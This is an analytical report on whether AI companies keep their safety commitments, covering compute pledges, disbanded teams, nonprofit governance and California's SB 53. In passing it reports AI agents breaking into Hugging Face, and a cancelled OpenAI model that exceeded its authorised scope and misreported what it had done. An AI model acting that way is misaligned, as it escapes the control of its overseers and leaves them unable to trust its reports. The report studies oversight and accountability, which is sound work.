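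METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, had already examined part of the evidence when it reviewed the August Risk Report with access to a private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had publicly put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. Readers of the public report would hardly have guessed that it was so close to two. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

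The episode partly supports Williams and Freund. Anthropic said it had crossed the threshold once doing so no longer meant stopping, and it based that finding on forecasts when it could have waited for firmer data. It also had a legal reason to be candid, since a company that hides a material risk from investors can be sued. Readers still can't check the finding, because Anthropic kept the forecasts confidential.

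Under the current policy, meeting the threshold doesn't require Anthropic to stop, but it does require the company to pursue ambitious security projects, keep central records of all important AI development, search those records for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems, and report on all of this with outside review.

### OpenAI's fifth of its computing power

OpenAI made its most measurable safety promise in July 2023, when it said it would devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to working out how to control AI much smarter than people. It set up a "superalignment" team, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to solve the problem within four years.

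In July 2023, OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", which was a fixed amount that wouldn't grow with the company's supply. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units then and doubled its supply every year. The team's 20 units would be a fifth of the total in the first year but only 2.5% in the fourth, when OpenAI had 800. OpenAI didn't publish the total or say whether "secured" covered chips it had ordered but not received, so the promise was nearly impossible to check from outside.

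Outsiders learned what happened from people who were there. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had been struggling for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". That month Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, reported that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips, although the team never came close to using the promised 20%. Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had much more to do and said it was committed to doing it. OpenAI dissolved the team and spread its work among other research groups.

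OpenAI still had until July 2027 to provide the rest, but that is a weak defence. It had promised the resources to a particular effort, and a company that means to catch up later doesn't usually close the team. Leike soon joined Anthropic, a competitor, but he had already made his complaint, and several other people confirmed its substance to Fortune. Of the cases here, this one comes closest to a large promise that a company simply didn't keep.

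A shortage of chips probably explains why OpenAI didn't give its safety team the computing power it had promised. In 2023 and 2024, any chip the team used was one OpenAI couldn't use to train models or run products for customers. OpenAI had been able to make the promise without yet refusing chips to anyone else.

### Closed teams and a missing word

The superalignment team was the first of several that OpenAI disbanded. In October 2024 the company closed its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for AI as capable as people. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, who was also lead author of the report on verifiable claims discussed at the start, left saying that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready. In early 2026 OpenAI disbanded a small Mission Alignment team it had created in September 2024. It described the change as routine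 reorganisation and gave the team's leader the title of chief futurist.

OpenAI also dissolved its Preparedness team, which tested models for catastrophic risks. Published accounts disagree about whether this happened before or after the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. If OpenAI closed the team before the break-in, critics can ask whether the team would have caught the warnings that the company missed in May and June. If it closed the team afterwards, the change could have been part of the company's response to the break-in. Neither interpretation deserves much confidence until a document confirms the date.

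Closing a team is also weaker evidence than it seems. Safety specialists who sit with the people building a model may influence it more than a separate group that writes memos. But a separate team has a budget that outsiders can ask about and a leader who can resign in protest, and both disappear when a company spreads the work across other teams. It matters more whether anyone at OpenAI can still stop a release on safety grounds, as somebody did in September 2026 (described below).

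The change in OpenAI's mission wording is weaker evidence. In its tax return for 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit said its mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its return for 2024, it left out "safely" and the clause about money, and said its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

The removal of the clause about financial return from OpenAI's mission statement is more interesting than the removal of "safely", which headlines focused on. OpenAI was by then preparing to give investors a larger claim on its profits, so the old sentence was becoming untrue. Including "safely" in a tax return had placed no burden on the company, and the shorter version repeats the wording of OpenAI's 2018 charter, which goes on to discuss safety at length.

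### Google, Meta and xAI

Google gave up an older promise for much the same reason as Anthropic. In 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon drone project, it pledged not to design AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed both pledges in February 2025. Demis Hassabis and his colleague James Manyika wrote that there was now a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead in AI. Google did this openly and had never promised that the pledges would be permanent. It had kept them for almost seven years, though the business it was turning down was small for much of that time.

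Google has handled one smaller promise less well. In 2023 it told the White House it would publish reports on the abilities and risks of its significant new models. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, and published a short report about three weeks later. Google said the first release was experimental, but the public could already use the model, and a safety report is most useful before people start relying on the product.

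Meta's best-documented reversal concerns openness. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg argued in an open letter that AI would be safer if companies let anyone download their models. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", citing new safety concerns. He had left room for this change by saying earlier that Meta might stop if a model became too dangerous, and people who fear that criminals will misuse downloadable models may welcome it. But by 2025 free release had also begun to help Meta's competitors, so the safety and business arguments both shifted against openness at about the same time.

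In February 2025, xAI published a draft safety framework and said it would release a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline in May and published the new version in August. Writing a document of a few pages would have cost xAI almost nothing, so expense can't excuse the delay. When a company fails to keep a promise this cheap, outsiders have little reason to expect it to keep an expensive one.

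### When companies paid a price

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that at many points Anthropic has "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026) answers in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a cost, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes circumstances leave it no choice.

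We can apply the calculation from the start of this report to four recent acts, three by Anthropic and one by OpenAI. The figures in the table are rough judgements of how many out of 100 sincere companies, and how many out of 100 insincere ones, would have done the same.

| Act | Sincere companies | Insincere companies | Estimate, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms, February 2026 | 50 | 10 | 83% |
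| Anthropic restricts Mythos, April 2026 | 90 | 55 | 62% |
| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | 70 | 45 | 61% |
| Anthropic delays its next model, November 2026 | 60 | 45 | 57% |

Multiplying these figures together to reach near certainty about Anthropic would be a mistake, because its three acts may not be independent evidence. The same motive, such as a wish to be known as the careful company, could explain all three.

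The Pentagon dispute deserves the most weight. The Pentagon, which had a contract with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic made its final decision after the government had threatened to punish it. The government then named the company a supply chain risk, a label that discourages other contractors from using its products. Anthropic's finance chief told a court that the government's actions could cut the company's 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. He had a legal reason to give a high figure, but even a tenth of it would exceed the value of the contract.

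Refusing also had commercial benefits. Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps within days, and some of Anthropic's engineers might have left if it had given in. But its leaders couldn't have counted on these benefits to cover the losses, and they had an easier option. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours and said that the agreement contained similar limits. An insincere company would most likely have looked for wording like that.

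Still, the refusal is evidence about two particular uses of AI. Amodei said current models were not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, but he didn't reject such weapons in principle. We can infer little from the refusal about whether Anthropic would give up its place at the front of the field, and the company dropped its promise to pause in the same week.

The cost of Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to release Mythos only to selected partners is harder to estimate. Mythos, the model with the 244-page system card, is good at hacking. The company lost the extra revenue that Mythos would have earned beyond its existing models, which customers kept buying. But it also had business reasons to restrict the model. Besides the scarce computing capacity and publicity already mentioned, an attack carried out with Mythos would have been ruinous for business. In Anthropic's favour, it published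 a system card that critics could check, even though most people couldn't buy the model. Its scaling policy also has no threshold for hacking, so the policy didn't require the company to restrict Mythos.

OpenAI gave up less than the headlines implied when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to release the model in October 2026, only weeks after GPT-6 Astra (Gangwar 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). It expected the new model to be much better at working without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said it did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of keeping to what the user had authorised and one of reporting honestly what it had done (Kanchwala 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (Parks 2026, *OpenAI scraps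 release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*) and confirmed the cancellation to CTV News (Ha 2026, *OpenAI scraps launch of latest model over security concerns*).

Suppose the better model would have raised OpenAI's revenue by 5%, and a repaired version arrived two months later. The loss would be less than 1% of a year's revenue. A purely commercial company might also have cancelled the release, because customers don't want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. OpenAI had special reason to worry about that in September, two months after its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

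The cancellation is meaningful because the failure was narrow. The model was slightly worse than its predecessor on two internal tests. Nobody outside OpenAI would have known, and a company that cared only about sales could have released it with a warning. The cancellation also answers the question about OpenAI's closed teams, at least for that month, since someone was still running safety tests that could stop a product.

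The newest case is the least certain. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reports more exactly that Anthropic moved the start of pre-training, the first and longest stage of building a model, from November to January. The difference matters because a company loses sales at once if it holds back a finished product, but only months later if it starts training late, and it may be able to make up some of that time.

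Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares rose about 7% when the market opened. This doesn't prove that the delay cost Anthropic nothing, because the announcement included other news, and rumours about a breakthrough in code-breaking had been circulating all weekend. But the increase makes it hard to argue that shareholders saw the delay as a serious sacrifice. Anthropic was also under pressure from critics. Days before its shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that it was not a safe AI laboratory, and more than 100 people protested outside its offices on the first day of trading.

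Moving staff may be the larger sacrifice. Amodei said Anthropic had shifted dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. A company racing its competitors can least spare these people. Fortune (2026) had reported in September that Anthropic had already moved about 150 product engineers to security since April. Anthropic still released new models after that, so how much these moves slow it down is uncertain.

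Anthropic's trial of a waiting period shows more exactly how far it will go by itself. Amodei wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before they use a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Until a law requires all developers to wait, Anthropic will try waiting 14 days.

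## Do nonprofit control and public benefit status hold a company to its mission?

A company can rewrite its own safety policy, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Its legal structure should be harder to change, and both OpenAI and Anthropic cite theirs as a reason to trust them. Public benefit status restricts a company very little. Nonprofit control can restrict it much more, but only if the people who run the nonprofit are willing to act against the business. Nine of the 11 people who run OpenAI's nonprofit also sit on the board of the business.

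### What the law asks of directors

Anthropic and OpenAI's business arm are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the company's charter. The statute doesn't specify how much weight each should get. A well-informed director with no conflict of interest meets this duty as long as some person of ordinary, sound judgement would have approved the decision.

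Suppose a company can release a model now, or spend three more months testing it and lose $2 billion in sales. Directors could justify waiting by saying they gave more weight to the mission, or justify releasing by saying that customers will benefit and the mission needs the money. A court would probably accept either justification. The law therefore protects a careful board from shareholders who want faster profits, but it does very little to stop a careless board from skipping the extra testing.

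The public can't sue to enforce the duty. Only shareholders can, and in a private company those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares. CalMatters reported that a 26% stake in OpenAI was worth $130 billion when the company restructured in October 2025. That implies the whole company was worth $500 billion and a 2% stake was worth $10 billion. Shareholders with that much stock may want the opposite of what the public wants, and sue because the directors gave the mission too much weight.

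A company can also give up its public benefit status. CNBC reported in 2025 that Elon Musk's xAI, originally a public benefit corporation in Nevada, had dropped that status by May 2024. At the time, Musk was suing OpenAI, which he accused of abandoning its mission.

### What OpenAI's nonprofit can order

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit arm in 2019. The nonprofit controlled the new arm, and investors' profits had a cap, which for the first investors was 100 times what they put in. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. Nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to intervene. Before OpenAI answered the petition in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), it talked to the attorneys general of California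 and Delaware and decided that the nonprofit would keep control.

OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring removed the cap on profits. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and special Class N shares that give it control. OpenAI called the result "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against the original plan, judged the result a substantial improvement on that plan but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

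As long as the Foundation holds the Class N shares, it alone appoints the company's directors. It can also remove them, but Not For Private Gain points out that this power is not exclusive. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell a material part of its business or create new shares that vote on directors. The Foundation has no direct say over prices, data centres or lobbying, so if it objects to the company's decisions in those areas, its remedy is to replace the directors.

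The strongest provision in the *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) between OpenAI and California Attorney General Rob Bonta concerns safety and security. On these issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests. This rule is much stricter than the balancing that Delaware law requires. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, obtained parallel terms.

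The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees this work, and the company must sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over safety decisions. The committee can stop a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair may attend every company board meeting but can't be a board member. The first chair under these terms is Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. He told Fortune (2025) that safety also includes the effects of AI models on people's mental health.

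The rule against considering shareholders' money matters partly because the Foundation is a large shareholder. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) gives the value of the Foundation's holdings at the end of 2025. If stopping a release cut that value by 10%, the Foundation would lose almost $17 billion, about 400 times what it gave away in grants that year. Even a director who cared only about the mission might hesitate to stop a release, because the money could do a lot of good.

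### Who can enforce the memorandum

If OpenAI breaks a term, Bonta can take it to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The memorandum sets no penalties, so he would have to ask the court for a remedy. He also keeps his ordinary powers over charities. Neither side can end the agreement alone. Members of a Foundation committee must be available to meet with his office twice a year, and senior company staff must be available to do so every quarter, but the public doesn't know what they discuss.

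The weakest point is that the Foundation's board is free to give up its Class N shares at any time, and most of its powers over the company depend on them. It must give Bonta 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control. That gives him time to go to court but no power to veto the change.

Musk tried to enforce the mission as a donor. He helped found OpenAI and invested $38 million in its first years, and he accused Altman and Brockman of turning it into a money-making business behind his back. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that Altman told the court he found it difficult "to even wrap my head around" the charge of stealing a charity. He said a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, OpenAI's lawyers also argued that Musk's gifts had not been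 specific enough to create a charitable trust, a legal arrangement that ties money to a stated purpose.

The nine jurors did not decide those questions because they found, after two hours on 18 May 2026, that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims. Musk said he had lost on "a calendar technicality" and would appeal. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact and she thought substantial evidence supported the jury's finding, Fortune (2026) reported.

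Musk is right that nobody ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, and no verdict supports his own statement that Altman and Brockman stole a charity. The case still shows how hard it is for a donor to enforce a mission that changes gradually. A donor may be unable to prove much at the first sign of change, but may miss the deadline to sue by waiting until the change is obvious.

The witnesses' sworn testimony was the more useful part of the trial. Kolter testified that his committee had twice "formally requested a delay" of a model, and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He said nobody at the company had pushed back. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". That is hard to reconcile with a memorandum that gives the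 nonprofit the final say on safety.

### The first year under the memorandum

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) checked 20 terms of the agreements. It rated OpenAI compliant on five and presumed it compliant on another eight, mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise. It found three cases of possible noncompliance and no definite ones. The other four terms were partly met, uncertain or not yet due. Its five writers work for Encode AI, which has fought OpenAI over state laws, and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, so they had a strong incentive to report any clear breach they found.

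The table brings some of the most important terms up to date with what happened later that month.

| What OpenAI agreed to | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The safety committee can stop releases | Kolter testified to two formal delays | Met |
| A second Foundation director stays off the company's board within a year | Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 | Met, with little to spare |
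| Most of the company's directors are independent | Altman is the only manager on the board, but others have business ties to OpenAI | Met on a narrow definition |
| The company publishes a progress report at least once a year | It had published none when Not For Private Gain checked, with the first due around late October | Not yet due in September |
| The company gives the Foundation the resources it reasonably needs | Nobody has publicly identified any staff who help the Foundation oversee safety | Unclear |
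| Directors consider only the mission on safety | The directors' reasons are private | Unclear |

The last term is the most valuable and the hardest to check. Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI potentially noncompliant with it because the company had resumed its hacking tests days after agents crashed an internal service, and the Hugging Face break-in followed. That sequence is good evidence of poor judgement, but the term governs what directors may take into account, and a director can make a terrible decision while thinking only of the mission. The staff who advised on 27 June that the test could continue weren't directors. To prove a breach, Bonta would need minutes, messages or testimony showing that the board had weighed money against safety.

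It is also unknown whether anyone told the safety committee about the warnings in May and June. If nobody did, the committee's power to stop a model was useless in the weeks when it was most needed. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing the investigation into the break-in.

Not For Private Gain doubts that a committee of part-time directors can do this without its own staff. Under the memorandum, the Foundation can easily get staff, because the company must provide whatever the Foundation reasonably needs free of charge, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what that is. So if the committee is short of staff, it is probably because the Foundation's board hasn't insisted. Nine of that board's 11 members also sit on the board of the company they would be asking.

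### The OpenAI Report Card

The *OpenAI Report Card*, a website that appeared in October 2026, gives a much harsher account of the same year. The site is very probably the work of EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups. It describes a May 2026 letter to Bonta as its own, and EyesOnOpenAI (2026) sent him one that month asking him to reopen the deal.

Its count of the directors is right. All of the Foundation's 11 directors except Kolter and Christiano are also directors of the company. In 2025, Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described the two boards as virtually identical and said the Foundation's members largely defer to Altman. In July 2026, OpenAI appointed two more directors, the bank executives David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards.

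OpenAI met the requirement by appointing Christiano, who joined on 9 September, about seven weeks before the late-October deadline. The card puts the gap at about six weeks and criticizes OpenAI for "just barely" meeting the requirement, but meeting a deadline is not a fault. The card's better point is that OpenAI did no more than the agreement required.

Christiano's appointment may not satisfy California's memorandum, which says that "at least one current NFP director", meaning a director of the nonprofit, will serve only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano wasn't a director when the parties signed it. If "current" refers to that date, someone already on both boards should have left the company's. According to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the Delaware version requires only two directors who don't serve on the company's board. Christiano's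 appointment clearly satisfies that. Bonta could reasonably accept the appointment under California's memorandum too, but that leaves more people on both boards than the stricter reading would.

The card also suggests that Christiano's appointment was a public relations move after the Hugging Face break-in. The OpenAI Foundation said instead that its governance is stronger with people who will "challenge prevailing assumptions". Both could be true. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later evaluated AI models for the US government, so he can judge technical evidence that most directors can't. He has a vote on the Foundation's board and a seat on its safety committee, but he is only an observer on the company's board. He also advises the government, where he has recused himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from model evaluations.

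The most serious charge is the card's claim that documents from the Musk trial revealed "a pattern of self-dealing". About two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo own shares. Altman also has a stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion, a fusion company that has discussed selling power to OpenAI. Taylor runs Sierra, an AI company that partners with OpenAI. Russell reports in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* that EyesOnOpenAI has asked Bonta to investigate the Cerebras contract.

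These are real conflicts of interest, but they don't show that self-dealing gave OpenAI a bad bargain. Delaware law allows a company to do business with a firm in which a director has a stake, for instance if directors without a stake know about it and approve the deal in good faith. OpenAI badly needs chips and electricity, and might have signed the same contracts anyway. The available evidence doesn't show whether the people with stakes stayed out of the decisions or whether anyone compared the prices with other offers. OpenAI could answer both questions without revealing trade secrets. It agreed to have strong conflict-of-interest policies, but Not For Private Gain says OpenAI hasn't disclosed the details. When CalMatters asked in 2025 about safeguards for the Foundation's independence, OpenAI did not respond.

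The definition of independence makes this worse, because the memorandum lets the company's board decide for itself whether a director has a relationship that could compromise their judgement. Vélez and Vince run companies that OpenAI features on its website as customers. A bank that buys AI software has much less to gain from OpenAI's decisions than a shareholder in one of OpenAI's suppliers, so these ties shouldn't all be treated alike. But outsiders don't know which ties the board would consider compromising.

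The Foundation must put OpenAI's mission ahead of profit. The company's directors must do so only on safety and security; on other matters, they may balance the mission against profit. The card's claim that the agreement and the law require OpenAI to put its mission first is therefore too strong. The card's criticisms of the mission wording and the closed safety teams concern events described in the previous section.

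### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has no nonprofit parent, but it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust some of the power to choose its directors. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. Anthropic describes the trust as an independent body that works to hold the company to its mission.

The Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove some of the directors. When Anthropic announced the arrangement in 2023, it said the Trust would be able to elect a majority of the board within four years. The Trust's choices have included Jay Kreps, who ran a software company, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, neither of whom was known primarily for work on AI safety.

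Unlike OpenAI's safety committee, the Trust has no general power to stop a release. Anthropic's safety policy requires the Trust's approval for certain risk reports, but Anthropic can revise that policy. No attorney general has a memorandum with the company, and its directors may balance safety against profit like those of any other public benefit corporation. The Trust is better protected against overlap with the board, though, because the trustees are a separate group from the directors they choose.

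Anthropic said in 2023 that a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders could also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. This is an important part of the argument in "Unless its governance changes, Anthropic is untrustworthy", a late 2025 essay by Mikhail Samin, who campaigns on AI safety. Samin argued that Anthropic's leaders had repeatedly moved away from what they told early supporters about racing and regulation, and that no strong independent body existed to stop them, so outsiders had to rely on the leaders' character.

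Removing the Trust might be harder than it sounds, because a Delaware company's board normally has to propose a charter change before shareholders can vote on it, and directors chosen by the Trust could refuse. How much protection this gives depends on the exact terms of the override. Anthropic also refused the Pentagon's demands at great expense, which is good evidence that its leaders don't care only about money. But that doesn't answer Samin, who was asking what would happen if those leaders changed their minds or left. Nobody has publicly credited the Trust with the refusal.

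In November 2026, Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, and the first day's closing price valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press. The new shares made up only about 5% of the total, far too few to outvote the existing owners. Control could shift later as employees and early investors sell their shares.

The sale made it much easier to sue. Shareholders in a listed public benefit corporation can sue over the balancing duty if they own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's first-day value, 2% would have been $35 billion, so the $2 million threshold applies. A small charity with a few wealthy supporters could now meet it, but so could almost any hedge fund, and the statute still gives directors wide discretion.

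### Google, Meta and Microsoft

Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Microsoft are ordinary companies with no public mission that a trust or nonprofit could enforce. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta, and Google's founders together hold about half of Alphabet's. Other shareholders would find it very hard to stop any of these men from delaying a dangerous model, or from releasing one. Microsoft has no controlling founder, so its directors answer to a large body of investors.

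After Google bought the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders spent years asking for a more independent legal structure. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the talks had ended without one. None of the three companies has promised as much as OpenAI, so each has fewer promises to break, but the public also has no special claim on them if their plans for AI go wrong.

### Which mechanism has changed a decision?

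A nonprofit board's greatest power is to dismiss the chief executive. David Schizer, a law professor who testified as an expert for Musk, said this is appropriate if the chief executive isn't advancing the mission, according to Piedmont Exedra. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of the company's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats. The board had full legal authority, but it couldn't run the company against the wishes of its staff and investors.

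The safety committee has done better with a smaller power. Kolter described two formal delays under oath, which show that OpenAI's safety directors can make the company wait. Nobody has said which models were delayed or for how long. The committee already had its authority before the memorandum, so the delays may have nothing to do with the agreement with Bonta.

The best-documented change came from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings. In December 2024 OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's control, and by May 2025 it had dropped that plan. Musk's lawsuit and public criticism may have contributed, but the OpenAI Foundation says the attorneys general "helped strengthen the governance framework". They had unusual leverage because they could have delayed the restructuring by going to court. Investors wanted the restructuring, and SoftBank could cut its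 investment if OpenAI didn't finish it by the end of 2025.

The attorneys general had less leverage once the deal closed. They could regain it if OpenAI sells shares to the public, which it reportedly plans to do in 2027 or sooner, because investors will want to know that no state is about to challenge the company's structure. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's power to appoint directors and the safety committee's contract will both survive the sale. The attorneys general would have much more leverage to insist on this before the sale than after.

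## Can the law turn a public statement into a duty?

A company can become legally bound by a specific statement about its own conduct. Forecasts and expressions of hope carry much less legal risk. Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to follow the safety rules they publish. Regulators in the United States and Europe are also examining what OpenAI and Anthropic have said and done, but their current cases against the two companies had not produced a penalty by early December 2026, so how far these laws reach is still mostly disputed.

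### California's SB 53

SB 53 covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Mondaq. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires these large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. They must also publish a report on each new model. The report must include the company's assessments of catastrophic risk under its own framework, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). A California Assembly committee defined such risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

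A company can violate California's SB 53 by failing to publish a required document, failing to follow its own framework, or making a statement the law forbids. Forbidden statements include materially false or misleading ones about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. This rule could apply to blog posts and interviews as well as formal reports. Only the attorney general can sue. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, penalties depend on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation.

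In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the document that the law requires. The company said it would give every new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The tier determines which safeguards the model needs.

On 14 September the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of releasing three models without any tiers: the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the system cards had no sections matching the four categories and did not mention the tiers.

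OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, and had rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for cyberattack. When it published the newer framework, OpenAI had said that the older one remained the foundation of its approach.

That is a partial answer on cyberattack, because readers can see that OpenAI considers Astra very dangerous. It doesn't help with loss of control, which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework does not assess. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does describe relevant tests of whether the model behaves as intended, and on 9 September the company added a warning that seeing no failures doesn't establish reliability. But OpenAI had promised a tier, and without one, outsiders can't tell which safeguards it was obliged to apply.

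OpenAI may have assigned the tiers and kept them private. If so, it may have followed its framework but left a required assessment out of its public reports. If it never assigned them, it seems to have broken the framework itself. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the tiers or explaining why it thought they weren't needed.

The maximum penalty would be $3 million if a court counted each release as one violation, or $12 million if it counted each of the 12 missing tiers separately. OpenAI could easily pay either sum, and a court might consider a missing tier a minor offence. Even for the smallest company with these duties, the $1 million maximum for one violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

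California Attorney General Rob Bonta has not announced any action over the tiers. At the end of September he served a subpoena on OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in. In *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), his office said the state was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws more broadly.

### Does SB 53 reward vague promises?

The Midas Project had made a similar accusation in February over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The group said this rating should have triggered extra safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developers' intentions. OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also called its own wording "ambiguous". Bonta's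 office would not say whether it was investigating.

In this dispute, the company benefited from its own unclear drafting. Courts often interpret an ambiguous insurance policy against the insurer because the insurer chose the words, but SB 53 contains no such rule.

Suppose one company promises to give every model a risk tier in four categories, and another promises to "consider relevant risks". If both then release a model after a brief internal discussion, the first has broken its framework, while the second can say that it considered the risks. The Assembly committee wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose, so the law gives them a reason to promise less. Fortune reported that Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the earlier accusation especially embarrassing for OpenAI "given how low the floor SB 53 sets". The Midas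 Project complains in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that companies write the standards others judge them by.

SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice both limit how vague a company's framework can be. SB 53 lists topics that every framework must cover, including how the company sets its danger thresholds. The European code calls for signatories to define risk tiers, and it names the same four categories that OpenAI uses. OpenAI wrote its framework to satisfy both sets of rules, so a detail it included for Europe may have become enforceable in California.

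A company can still change its framework, but if the change is material, SB 53 requires it to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. OpenAI could therefore drop the tiers for future models, though that would not excuse earlier breaches. To create a lasting duty, a legislature would have to set some of the standards itself.

### A serious incident outside the law

SB 53 also requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told legislators in August that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The break-in would nonetheless seem to be an obvious example of a critical safety incident.

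LawAI, a legal research institute, explained why. The law recognises four kinds of critical incident, and three clearly did not apply. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape control. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. LawAI thought the break-in might meet some of these conditions but doubted that it met them all.

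After the hack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026). Its requests included shutdown controls and independent audits, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. OpenAI deserves some credit for asking, since the existing law had just left it with no duty to report.

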